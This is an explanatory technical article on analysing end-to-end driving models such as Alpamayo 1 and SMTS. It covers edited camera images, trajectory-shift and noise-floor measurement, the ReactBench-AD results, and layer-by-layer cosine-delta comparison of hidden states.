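# Comparing the layers of a driving model on original and edited camera images

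## How a driving model turns camera images into a trajectory

An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network that takes in camera images and outputs a steering command or a planned path. Conventional self-driving software splits this work among modules for perception, localisation, planning and control. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, ran about thirty modules. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that an engineer can trace a modular system's mistake back to, say, a missed detection, but a single network has few intermediate outputs to inspect. Researchers have therefore begun to look at the network's internal numbers directly. One method is to edit a camera image, for instance by painting out a pedestrian, run the network on both versions, and compare the internal numbers layer by layer.

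Early end-to-end networks output a steering angle. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, for example, computed one from camera and laser range finder images. Many current models instead output a trajectory, a list of positions (waypoints) that the car should pass through over the next five or six seconds. These models usually take in the car's recent motion as well as the images, and often a route command such as "left". Most are trained by imitation, which adjusts the network until its output resembles what a human driver did in the same situation.

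### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The models discussed here are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens. A token is one position in the sequence and may represent a patch of an image, a piece of text or a stretch of past motion. For each token, the network holds a vector, a list of perhaps hundreds or thousands of numbers. A layer (some papers call it a block) takes the vectors of all the tokens and computes a new vector for each. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer.

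The network first converts the pixel values of each image patch, such as one showing a pedestrian's legs, into a vector. In each layer, learned matrices turn that vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. In a step called attention, the layer compares the patch's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the other tokens' values to the patch's vector in those proportions. A small feed-forward network then processes the result, and the next layer repeats these steps on the output.

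After a few layers, the hidden state at the position of the pedestrian's legs no longer describes only the legs. It may also contain information about the crossing beneath them or the car beside them, and hidden states at other positions may contain information about the pedestrian. A token's position therefore shows where its information originated, but in deeper layers it is a less reliable guide to what the hidden state contains.

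### Alpamayo 1

Alpamayo 1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA). NVIDIA took a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, and added a trajectory expert, which produces driving actions. NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), lists 8.2 billion parameters for the vision-language backbone and 2.3 billion for the trajectory expert. The model receives four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, and 16 past waypoints spaced 0.1 seconds apart. It returns a short text and 64 future waypoints covering 6.4 seconds.

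The images pass first through a vision encoder. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) removed objects from this model's front-camera view and measured the effect inside the model. It reports 27 blocks in the encoder, 36 layers in the language model and 36 in the trajectory expert. After neighbouring patches are merged, the encoder's output is 180 tokens per image. At the model's working resolution of 576 by 320 pixels, each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a distant pedestrian may fit inside a single token while a nearby bus covers dozens.

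The language model then processes a sequence of 3,006 tokens, of which 2,880 come from sixteen images and 126 from past motion and the text prompt. It generates its written reasoning, a brief statement of a driving decision and its cause (for example, slowing because the car ahead has stopped), and adds each new piece of text to the end of the sequence. The images come first, followed by past motion and then the reasoning. A token's hidden states can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an image token's hidden states cannot depend on the reasoning. The last token before the expert starts, called the handoff token, can depend on the whole sequence.

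The trajectory expert starts from random noise and removes it in steps, a technique called flow matching. NVIDIA's researchers set out the procedure in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). For training they take the controls *a* that reproduce a human driver's path, draw random noise *ε*, and mix the two:

aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε, with t between 0 and 1.

The expert learns to output the difference a − ε, the direction from the noise to the human's controls. When the model drives, it starts with pure noise at t = 0, uses the expert to compute a direction, moves a tenth of the way along it, and repeats. Ten such steps produce 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which a simple model of vehicle motion converts into waypoints. The expert runs all 36 of what Panda and colleagues call "denoising layers" at each of the ten denoising steps.

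Since the starting noise is random, the same images can give a different path on each run. Any comparison between an original and an edited image has to allow for this variation.

### What the trajectory expert reads

According to *Alpamayo-R1*, at each denoising step the expert takes in the current noisy controls and the cached keys and values that the language model computed for the whole sequence of images, past motion and reasoning. The expert attends to these keys and values directly, rather than relying only on the handoff token's vector.

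Which layer's cache each expert layer uses is less explicit. The expert's tenth layer very probably reads the cache of the language model's tenth layer, and so on for the other layers, but this is an inference from the matching shapes of the expert and the language model. Both have the same number of attention heads and the same attention dimensions, and Panda and colleagues count 36 layers in each.

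The handoff token is therefore one of more than three thousand positions the expert can read. If an edit changes the tokens where a pedestrian stood, the expert can read the change from those tokens, at whatever depth it appears, even if the handoff token hardly changes. Panda and colleagues report removals that barely change the handoff token but still shift the path.

Each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden states entering it, so the cache holds nothing from the output of the 36th and last layer. The model uses that output to choose the next piece of text. A difference that appears only in that output can therefore affect the trajectory only by changing the generated text.

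Training also separates the two networks. NVIDIA's researchers block the expert's errors from adjusting the language model's weights, so the language model instead learns about driving by predicting the reasoning text and then the human's path, written as 128 discrete tokens. According to the caption of the paper's overview figure, the expert converts these tokens into waypoints. But in the more detailed training section, the researchers write that they do not use the tokens at inference, when the trained model runs.

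### The names of the Alpamayo models

Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1 are the same model. NVIDIA released the weights as R1 in December 2025 and changed the name at the CES trade show in January 2026, though the paper and the download page still use the old name. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) also calls it Alpamayo 1 Nano.

According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 came out in March 2026 and is the same size as Alpamayo 1 but uses a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2. NVIDIA trained it further with reinforcement learning and added support for navigation instructions and varying numbers of cameras. Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights followed in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and another new backbone. All three generations combine a reasoning backbone with an expert that generates the path by removing noise. However, their hidden states differ, so a finding about a particular layer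 of Alpamayo 1 may not hold for the same layer of its successors.

### The Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer

The other main test case is a much smaller model, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS), which uses one front camera and generates no text. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, and built it partly so that its planning would be easy to inspect.

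An image encoder already trained by other researchers turns the picture into a 32-by-32 grid of tokens, each a vector of 384 numbers. Gagvani and colleagues froze this encoder, so training on driving data did not change it, and trained a small adapter on top of it. The model receives the vehicle's past motion separately, as 16 records of position, velocity and acceleration covering four seconds. These records and the route command (straight, left or right) form a list of 99 numbers, which a learned projection converts into one more token, the query token.

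Four transformer blocks then update only the query token. In each block, the token attends to the image tokens and takes in the information that the learned weights select. The model uses the token's final hidden state to compute 50 candidate sequences of acceleration and turning rate, and converts each into a five-second path of 20 waypoints. A scoring network estimates how far each candidate will lie from the path the human drove, and SMTS returns the candidate with the lowest estimate. In training, only the five candidates closest to the human's path count towards the loss, so the others can cover different manoeuvres. As a result, a slight change in the scores can make the output path jump to a quite different candidate, which matters when comparing runs.

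The layers of SMTS are more convenient to study than those of Alpamayo 1 because whatever the image contributes to the path must pass through a single vector of 384 numbers, the final hidden state of the query token. Gagvani and colleagues looked in this vector for sparse features that respond to image edits.

### Displacement errors and open-loop testing

Developers usually grade a predicted path against the one a human driver actually took. If ŷₜ is the predicted position at step t, yₜ the recorded one, and T the number of steps, then

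average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

final displacement error (FDE) = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

The average and final errors are both in metres. A path that drifts off late has a large final error but a smaller average error. For models that sample several paths, a common variant is minADE₆, the lowest average error among six samples. This measure is generous because picking the best sample requires the recorded path, which a car on the road does not have.

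SMTS reaches an ADE of 1.40 m on held-out recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 m for three comparable planners. NVIDIA reports a minADE₆ of 1.22 m for Alpamayo 1 on 937 difficult samples from its own dataset. SMTS and Alpamayo 1 can't be ranked from these figures, because the scenes, time horizons and number of attempts differ.

Each of these scores comes from open-loop testing. The model predicts a path from a recorded scene, and the tester measures the error. The car in the recording still follows its original path, so the model's output does not affect what it receives next. NVIDIA gives the example of a predicted lane change, where the vehicle in the next lane may keep to its recorded course even though a real driver would have reacted. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out each predicted action and generates new images from the result, so small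 errors can build up into situations that the training data never contained. The experiments on SMTS and the object removals on Alpamayo 1 are both open-loop, so they can show that an edit changes a predicted path, but not whether the car would have hit anything.

### Why a good score does not show that the model uses the image

Cars seldom change their motion abruptly. If a car cruising on a straight road decelerates at 0.1 metres per second squared, a forecast that ignores the road and extends the current speed for five seconds will be off by 1.25 m at the end and by about 0.4 m on average. Tampuu and colleagues note that steady, straight driving dominates driving datasets, and that imitation learning readily picks up spurious correlations from them.

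Gagvani and colleagues cite two earlier papers as showing that a car's own past state is enough for high performance on open-loop benchmarks: *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* by Li and colleagues, and a re-examination of the nuScenes benchmark by Zhai and colleagues. A model can therefore reach a fairly low average displacement error (ADE) while making little use of its cameras.

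SMTS has a partial defence against simply extending the car's past motion. Past motion enters the network only through the initial query token, which must then gather visual information by attention. The Waymo recordings also concentrate on rare scenes, such as construction sites and complicated junctions, where extending the current motion should work less well. But past motion also affects the trajectory after the network has finished, because the calculation that turns accelerations into waypoints starts from the car's last recorded speed and heading. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the network outputs zeros, SMTS still produces a straight path 50 metres long, whatever the images show.

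An average error can also hide a model's failure to respond to one kind of object. Suppose a model follows lanes and traffic lights correctly but ignores pedestrians, and this adds 10 metres of error in one frame out of a hundred. Its ADE rises by 0.1 m, about the same as the gap between SMTS and the models it is compared with. An experimenter has to keep the past motion and the route command fixed and change only the image to find out whether the pedestrian affects the path.

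## Editing the input: what a matched pair of images isolates

A matched pair is an original input and an edited copy that should differ in only one respect. For example, Gagvani and colleagues replace the front-camera frame of SMTS with an edited image, leave its other inputs unchanged, and rerun the planner.

Write x for the original image, x′ for the edited one, s for the other inputs, z for any random noise and f for the model. The effect of the edit is then

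f(x′, s, z) − f(x, s, z).

For a path of T waypoints, this difference is a list of T displacements. Researchers usually reduce it to a single trajectory shift in metres, the average distance between matching waypoints:

D = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ(x′) − ŷₜ(x)‖

The formula is the same as for average displacement error, but both paths come from the model. It measures how much the edit changes the plan, not whether the plan is good.

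If both runs use the same noise, the edit causes the whole difference between them, apart from tiny rounding errors. Nobody could repeat a scene on a real street with this much control. But we can be certain of the edit's effect only for that model, scene, draw of noise and set of changed pixels.

The trajectory shift also has no direction, so a plan that stops a metre earlier counts the same as one that runs a metre further. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, removed pedestrians from recorded scenes and compared the plans of six driving models with and without them. Among 121 cases in which the plan moved, the pedestrian's presence increased the car's clearance in 43 and reduced it in 42, a difference that the average size of the shift would not show.

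### From changed pixels to a missing pedestrian

"This pedestrian moved the path by half a metre" is a stronger claim than "these pixels moved the path by half a metre", because it requires the edited input to match what the car would have recorded without the pedestrian there. A real pedestrian leaves traces outside their own outline, and most edits miss some of them.

To remove a pedestrian from an image, Yang and colleagues outline the pedestrian with a segmentation model, keep the outline within the pedestrian's bounding box, widen it by nine pixels and fill it in. A long shadow would fall outside that area and stay in the picture, as would a reflection in a wet road or a car door. With the sun 15 degrees above the horizon, a person 1.7 m tall casts a shadow more than 6 m long.

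The pedestrian may also appear in another camera's image. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, takes a wide and a telephoto view of the road ahead, so erasing a person from one can leave them visible in the other. The comparison would then measure the model's response to contradictory views. Yang and colleagues edited only the front camera's images, so they kept only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian.

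Removing the pedestrian from only the latest of four frames causes a similar problem. The pedestrian disappears within a tenth of a second, which doesn't happen on real roads.

Past motion is harder to deal with because editing the image doesn't change it. If the human driver had already begun to brake for the pedestrian, the record of past motion includes that braking, and the model may keep slowing down even after the pedestrian is removed from the image. Yang and colleagues found that the recorded car was standing still in most of their scenes, so they also ran the models with input speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. Another way to avoid the problem is to insert a pedestrian into a scene where the driver met none.

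Leftover traces of an object usually make its effect look too small, because the model can still respond to the shadow or the second view. Marks left by the editing tool tend to make the effect look too large.

### Kinds of edit

Researchers were removing road users from driving inputs well before the current models. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) tried to identify the road user that makes a car stop. Their model classified about a second of video as "Go" or "Stop". For each "Stop", they removed the detected road users one at a time from every frame and picked the one whose removal gave the highest "Go" score.

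They removed road users from images by masking them. Their network used partial convolutions, layers that take a mask along with the image and leave out the masked pixels. They also trained it on masked scenes. When the human driver was going, they masked a random road user and kept the label "Go", assuming the driver would still have gone. This training affected which road user the method picked as important. With it, the method picked the one human annotators had marked in 49.2% of test frames with crossing vehicles and 35.7% of those with crossing pedestrians, compared with 39.9% and 27.4% without it. The second gain is a rough estimate because only 84 test frames had crossing pedestrians.

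Blanking is a cruder method in which the experimenter sets an entire input to zero. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this to a planner in the CARLA driving simulator, one input at a time. Performance fell sharply without the bird's-eye-view features, a map-like summary of the camera and laser data, but barely changed without the separate lists of obstacles and stop signs. The researchers concluded that these lists were insignificant. That seems too strong, because the bird's-eye-view features can also show obstacles, so the planner may have got the same information from them.

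Another drawback of covering a pedestrian with a black rectangle is that driving models seldom see black rectangles in training. Panda and colleagues therefore made their set of edited images, Counter-nuScenes, with photorealistic inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible background. They argue that this keeps the edited image close to the driving model's training data, so that a change in the output reflects the missing object and not a rendering fault. Inpainting surely helps, but researchers still need to measure how much of the effect comes from the inpainting itself.

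Yang and colleagues tested edits made with LaMa, an older inpainting tool. They first ran an independent object detector over the images. It found the target pedestrian in every original and still found it in 8.5% of the edited versions. They then pasted inpainted patches onto empty road, and these produced 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

In instruction-guided editing, the experimenter describes the change in words and an image model redraws the picture. Gagvani and colleagues automated the whole process. A detector lists the objects in the scene, a vision-language model proposes at most one edit, and an image editor carries it out. If no edit applies, or the proposal is invalid, the pipeline skips the scene. This makes many kinds of edit easy to produce, but the editor may also change parts of the image that the instruction didn't cover.

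*SparseWAM* (2026), a study of compressed image representations for driving, lists ways such edits can fail silently: the target may stay partly visible, another vehicle may change, or the road layout may shift. Its researchers made 400 pairs in each of four categories (removing the vehicle ahead, inserting a pedestrian, night and rain). Two annotators inspected every pair to check that the edit was complete, that the road, other road users and viewpoint had not changed, and that the picture looked real.

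Removal seems easier than insertion for these editors. *TrafficImag* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on images from fixed roadside cameras. The best completed 90.0% of removals and 76.7% of insertions, and the other three showed a similar gap. Roadside views differ from those of a moving car, so the percentages may not hold for car cameras.

Compositing gives the experimenter more control. Software renders a three-dimensional object from the camera's exact position and pastes it into the photograph without changing any other pixels. However, the object may look slightly artificial.

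Some models take a list of road users and their positions instead of images, so deleting a road user leaves no visual traces. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked five people per scene to mark every road user that influenced the driver, and counted a road user as relevant if any of the five marked it. On average, 13% were relevant. Deleting all the others should leave a good forecast of the car's path unchanged. In the forecasting models they tested, the absolute change in error (minADE) averaged 0.07 to 0.23 m per example, or 25–38% of the original error. They used absolute changes because the error often fell after a deletion, and rises and falls would have cancelled out.

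A year later, Zemni, Chen and colleagues, in *OCTET*, turned the procedure round. Instead of choosing an edit and measuring its effect, they chose an effect and searched for the smallest edit that produces it. Their image generator builds a street scene from 40 "blobs", each with a position, a shape and an appearance. Let z now stand for the blob settings, z₀ for the settings that best reproduce the original photo, G for the generator, M for the decision model and y for the opposite decision. The search minimises

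loss(M(G(z)), y) + λ · ‖z − z₀‖₁,

where λ sets the penalty for changing the scene. For a classifier that judged a left turn to be possible, the search moved the parked cars on the left closer until the answer flipped. But the generator cannot reproduce the photograph exactly. The proper comparison is between the edited scene and the generator's own reconstruction, and the method works only if the reconstruction still gets the original decision. An edit found this way is also one that the search selected for its effect on the model, so it shows what can change a decision and not what usually does.

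### ReactBench-AD

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, used compositing to put obstacles in a car's path. In a recorded scene, they found where the car's front bumper was 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later. At that point they placed a standing pedestrian, a stationary car, or a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres per second and arrives at the same moment as the bumper. A car that carried on as recorded would hit the object.

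The editing procedure renders the object into all four frames of recent history and up to four camera views, hides any part that should lie behind something nearer, and matches the object's colour, blur and noise to the original images. An automatic check confirms that only pixels of the object and its shadow have changed. The shadow is only the dark patch where the object touches the ground. The procedure does not render direct sunlight or the long shadows it casts.

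The benchmark has 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a widely used set of recorded drives, and 1,045 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset. The cars travel at 5 to 40 km/h. Theodoridis and colleagues tested four VLAs (Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive) and two world-action models (DriveWAM and SimWAM), which build on a video generator instead of a vision-language model. Only the Alpamayo models ran on both datasets. On NAVSIM they received images from fewer cameras than usual, with frames 0.5 seconds apart instead of 0.1, so their NVIDIA results are the fairer test.

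Let Sᴱ be the edited scene, yᴼ the path the model plans from the original images and yᴱ the path it plans from the edited ones. For any score M, the edit effect is

ΔM = M(yᴱ; Sᴱ) − M(yᴼ; Sᴱ).

Both paths are tested in the edited scene, including the one planned from the original image, so that the model gets no credit for plans that are safe by luck. With a car inserted two seconds ahead on NAVSIM, 32.6% of Alpamayo 2's plans were safe, but 10.2% would have been safe even without the car in the model's input, for instance because the model was already planning to drive more slowly than the human did. The edit effect is the difference, 22.4 percentage points.

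The table gives this effect for the longest warning time, two seconds. A plan counts as safe if it causes no collision over four seconds and, on NAVSIM, also stays within the drivable area.

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
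| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

Even in the best case, when Alpamayo 1.5 faced a standing pedestrian, 62% of its plans were unsafe. At a steady 30 km/h, an object two seconds ahead is about 17 m away, and the car can stop in time with a fairly gentle deceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared. At half a second, it would need to brake at 8.3 metres per second squared, slightly more than the 8 that Theodoridis and colleagues take as the limit on a dry road. They found that some of the half-second collisions were unavoidable, but excluding those scenes changed the results by at most 0.2 points.

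A model might react and still crash, so the evaluation also includes a trajectory invariance rate, the share of pairs whose two paths differ by less than a chosen distance on average. For AutoVLA with a crossing pedestrian, 34.9% of pairs differed by less than 5 cm. That figure depends on which side cameras the model receives, and AutoVLA's released code and paper differ on this. With the cameras described in the paper, the share rises to 61.4%.

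Rendering faults can't be the main reason that ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM ignored the rendered objects. An ordinary detector found 99.3% of these objects, but that only shows that a detector can see them. A better check used 308 real scenes with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead. The researchers left the images alone and edited the record of the car's own motion, so that the car appeared to be approaching too fast. The three models produced no safe plans with a second or less to go, and at most 1% of their plans were safe at 1.5 seconds.

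The Alpamayo models' written reasoning also rules out the explanation that they failed to notice the pedestrians. In the vast majority of scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the text changed to an instruction to slow down or stop and mentioned the pedestrian, but in most cases the path still did not slow enough to avoid a collision. Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 described the standing pedestrian as standing in the lane at similar rates (60% and 56%), but over the last half second, Alpamayo 1.5's plan was on average 13.0 km/h slower than its plan for the original scene, while Alpamayo 2's was only 7.7 km/h slower. The text described inserted cars as stationary in only 33% and 24% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 mostly wrote that it would keep its distance, as if the car ahead were moving.

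Theodoridis and colleagues then swapped the reasoning texts, giving the model the images from one version of a scene and the text from the other. Showing the object in the images improved safety more than mentioning it in the text. When the object was visible, the matching text also helped. They also replaced the text with a fixed order to make a full stop immediately. This raised Alpamayo 1.5's collision-free share by 6.9 to 15.3 points, depending on the object, but the model still collided in more than half the scenes. For Alpamayo 2, no fixed text changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

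They attribute the pedestrian failures mainly to a "miscommunication" between the language model and the trajectory expert. Their description of how the two are connected also supports an inference about Alpamayo 1, because in both of its successors each layer of the expert reads the cache of the corresponding language-model layer.

A fine-tuning experiment on ReCogDrive suggests that some of these models lack the braking behaviour more than the ability to see the object. The researchers made 11,742 training examples with an object in the path and gave each an artificial target in which the car follows the recorded line but brakes to stop a metre short of the object. They added the same number of examples with the object shifted four metres to the side, so that the model would not learn to brake at any sign of rendering. Then they trained only the action head, the part that outputs the path,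 for 276 steps.

The edit effect, averaged over the warning times, rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while ReCogDrive's ordinary NAVSIM score barely changed (86.2 to 86.0). With animals, which the training examples did not include, the effect rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In the 308 real scenes, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. Since the vision-language model stayed frozen, its output must already have contained enough information about the blocked road for the action head to learn from, although the original action head used almost none of it.

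Ordinary training may even have weakened the response. ReCogDrive was trained in three stages: general driving tasks, imitation of human paths, and reinforcement learning on the NAVSIM score. For stationary cars at low speed, the edit effect fell from 10.4 to 4.9 to 3.3 points over those stages, while the NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 90.8. The action head also changed between the first two stages, so imitation may not account for all of the first drop.

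All of this testing is open-loop. A real car replans several times a second, so it might brake on a later plan, but the benchmark does not test whether it would.

### Noise floors and harmless edits

A trajectory shift of 0.5 m means little without the noise floor, which is how far the trajectory shifts when nothing relevant has changed.

For models that start from random noise, running the same input again with a new random seed gives one baseline for judging an edit's effect. Theodoridis and colleagues did this on 300 unedited scenes, changing only the expert's starting noise and keeping the images and written reasoning fixed. The path moved by an average of 0.68 m for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.69 m for Alpamayo 2. At the four-second point, the two runs were almost 2 m apart. Comparing an original and an edited image with different seeds would therefore show a shift of roughly 0.7 m even if the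 edit had no effect. Averaging over more scenes would not remove this shift, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out.

Using the same noise for both images in a pair ensures that an edit with no effect gives a shift of zero. Theodoridis and colleagues use the same seed for both images, and Yang and colleagues do so for DiffusionDrive, one of their six models. The result still depends on that one draw of noise, so averaging over several seeds is worthwhile. When a model writes out its reasoning, an edit that changes one sampled word can change the rest of the text, and the path with it, even with the same seed. The edit causes that difference, but the difference may have little to do with the object.

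Using the same noise for both images shows whether the edit changed the path, while repeating runs with new seeds shows how large that change is relative to random variation. If removing a cyclist shifts the path by 0.3 m under shared noise, the edit caused the shift, but a new seed would move the path more than twice as far.

Varying the seed does not give a useful noise floor for the early parts of the network. In Alpamayo 1, the image tokens come before the written reasoning, and randomness enters only with the text and the expert. The hidden states of the image tokens are therefore the same for every seed, so the noise floor is zero and any edit, even a smudge on the tarmac, will exceed it.

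A harmless edit, such as repainting a patch of empty road, can control for the effect of the editing tool itself. It should use the same tool on a patch of the same size, at a similar distance from the camera and in the same frames. If removing a pedestrian shifts the path by 0.30 m and ten repaintings of nearby road shift it by 0.02 to 0.05 m, the tool explains little of the effect. If the repaintings shift it by as much as 0.25 m, the removal is almost no evidence that the model responded to the pedestrian. The 5–17% that Yang and colleagues measured is reassuring, but it applies to their tool, their models and the planned path, and hidden states may be more sensitive.

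Repainting the road only tests whether the model reacts to marks left by the editing tool. It can't show whether the model reacts specifically to this pedestrian in this place or would react to any pedestrian anywhere. To test that, the experimenter can insert the same figure outside the car's path, much as Theodoridis and colleagues used objects shifted sideways in training.

Yang and colleagues also tried a much larger edit that they regard as irrelevant, darkening the image, tinting it blue and adding grain to imitate night. In all six models, this moved the plan further than removing the pedestrian did. On average, removing the pedestrian moved the plan only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the night edit did.

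This may not count as a noise floor, because the night filter alters every pixel and a removal alters only a few. The filter also hid about one pedestrian in ten from the detector, and a careful driver might slow down in the dark. But caution can't explain why three of the models planned to go faster, DiffusionDrive by 37%.

The same study sets a strict test for avoidance. The pedestrian's presence in the image must move the plan by at least 0.5 m, add at least 0.5 m of clearance and, where a night version exists, move the plan further than the night filter does. At the recorded speeds, 35 of 1,476 combinations of scene and model passed. With the speeds set to 4 and 8 metres per second, Yang and colleagues looked only at cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's position, and 15 of these 787 cases (1.9%) passed.

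Alpamayo 1.5 looks considerably worse here than in *ReactBench-AD*, but the two sets of results need not conflict. Theodoridis and colleagues put an obstacle directly in the path of a moving car and, on the NVIDIA scenes, gave the model a familiar kind of input. Yang and colleagues removed real pedestrians near the path and compared only the first 2.5 seconds of each plan. The recorded car was usually stationary, and they overrode its speed while the images still showed the original scene. A stationary car may also have another reason to wait.

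### Two sufficient causes

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light while a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Either would be enough to keep it there. A model that handles both correctly would plan these distances:

| What the image shows | Planned distance |
|---|---|
| Red light and pedestrian | 0 m |
| Red light only | 0 m |
| Pedestrian only | 0 m |
| Neither | 30 m |

Removing only the pedestrian or only the red light from the original image has no effect, but removing both adds 30 m. A model that had never learned to detect pedestrians would also show no effect from removing the pedestrian alone.

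Li, Chan and Chen ran into this problem in 2020. When a car stops behind another at a red light, annotators name the car ahead as the cause, but deleting that car might not make the driver go, because the light is still red. So they did not train their model to predict "Go" whenever the marked cause disappeared. Roelofs and colleagues used the case of two pedestrians blocking the same path to argue for human labels over deleting one road user at a time.

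Human labels have a related weakness. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticises the *Causal Agents* benchmark because people labelled road users as irrelevant one at a time, while the test deleted them in groups. Road users who each seem irrelevant may matter together, so part of the 25–38% change in error could be a reasonable response to a change in the scene that mattered.

The direct solution is to make all four images in the table. The experimenter can then see that the pedestrian matters when the light is absent. The four separate results are more informative than one number per object, but if such a number is needed, the Shapley value from game theory averages each object's effect over both orders of removal. Removing the pedestrian adds 0 m if done before removing the light and 30 m if done after, so the pedestrian's share is 15 m. The light's share is also 15 m.

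Testing every combination of removals for ten objects takes 1,024 images, including the original, although the original, the ten single removals and the 45 pairs need only 56. Inserting an object into an otherwise clear road, as Theodoridis and colleagues mostly do, often avoids the need to test combinations because something else is less likely to be stopping the car already.

When an edit removes the pedestrian but leaves the light red, the model's path may not change, but the hidden states at the pedestrian's position still can. An unchanged path therefore does not show that the model failed to detect the pedestrian, which is a reason to examine the hidden states as well.

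## Measuring how far two runs differ at each layer

To find where removing a pedestrian changes a model's hidden states, an experimenter runs the model on both images of a matched pair and saves the hidden states from each run. Let h be a token's hidden state after one layer in the original run, and h′ its hidden state after the same layer in the edited run. Both runs use the same weights, so the 500th number in h and the 500th number in h′ come from the same calculation, and the experimenter can compare h and h′ number by number. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of difference against depth.

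There are three common ways to reduce the two lists to one number:

Euclidean distance = ‖h′ − h‖

relative distance = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

cosine delta: δ = 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates), and h · h′ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The cosine delta depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Panda and colleagues used it for Alpamayo 1.

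If an edit doubled every number in a hidden state, the relative distance would be 100% but the cosine delta would be zero, because the cosine delta ignores length. Ignoring length is partly reasonable. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer in the LLaMA family of language models divides a token's vector by its root mean square before using it, which cancels the overall length. But the layer also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, so the vector it uses has different proportions from the one the experimenter saved. In a model of this design, the difference measured after the normalisation step better reflects what the next layer uses.

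### Which tokens to compare

The comparison only works if the tokens in the two runs match. Image tokens match because both images have the same grid of patches, but the written reasoning may differ. If the text in one run is two words longer, the last tokens of the two runs follow different sentences, and their cosine delta reflects both the image edit and the change in wording. The experimenter can avoid this by forcing the same text in both runs or by measuring before the text begins.

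Panda and colleagues project the object's bounding box onto the patch grid and average the cosine deltas of the tokens it covers. An edit to the object should show up first in these tokens. In deeper layers, the average misses any changes that attention has copied to other tokens. The box also includes some background.

Averaging over all 180 tokens of an image picks up changes that have spread, but it dilutes local ones. If a pedestrian covers four tokens with a cosine delta of 0.09 each and nothing else changes, the average is 0.002. A delta of 0.002 at every token would give the same average, so it helps to plot the average delta over the object's tokens alongside the average over the whole image.

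Comparing two runs at the last token measures only the differences that attention has carried to that token. This is enough for SMTS, where the image affects the path only through the query token, but not for Alpamayo 1, whose expert also reads the other tokens.

If an experimenter averages the hidden states of all the patches before computing a cosine delta, opposite changes in different patches cancel, and the delta may be close to zero. Computing a delta for each patch and then averaging the deltas avoids this.

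### Reading a cosine delta

Cosine deltas look smaller than the changes behind them. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖h′ − h‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖h′‖² − 2 h · h′.

If the two vectors have equal length, dividing by ‖h‖² leaves

relative distance = √(2δ).

For small angles, √(2δ) is also roughly the angle in radians. The table assumes equal lengths. If the edit multiplies the length by a factor k, the squared relative distance becomes (k − 1)² + 2kδ.

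| Cosine delta | Relative distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.04% | 0.03° |
| 0.0002 | 2% | 1.1° |
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 2.6° |
| 0.005 | 10% | 5.7° |
| 0.02 | 20% | 11.5° |
| 0.06 | 35% | 19.9° |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60° |
| 1 | 141% | 90° |

In Alpamayo 1, the median cosine delta at the handoff token is 0.0002, and the average at the patches of removed buses reaches about 0.06. The second is 300 times the first, but the corresponding relative distance is only about 17 times as large. A plot of cosine deltas therefore makes peaks stand out more from the flat stretches than a plot of distances would.

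Converting an average cosine delta to a relative distance can overstate the average distance. Suppose 99 removals have no effect on a hidden state and one has a delta of 0.02. The average delta is 0.0002, which converts to a relative distance of 2%. The true average distance is 0.2%, because one removal has a distance of 20% and the others have a distance of zero.

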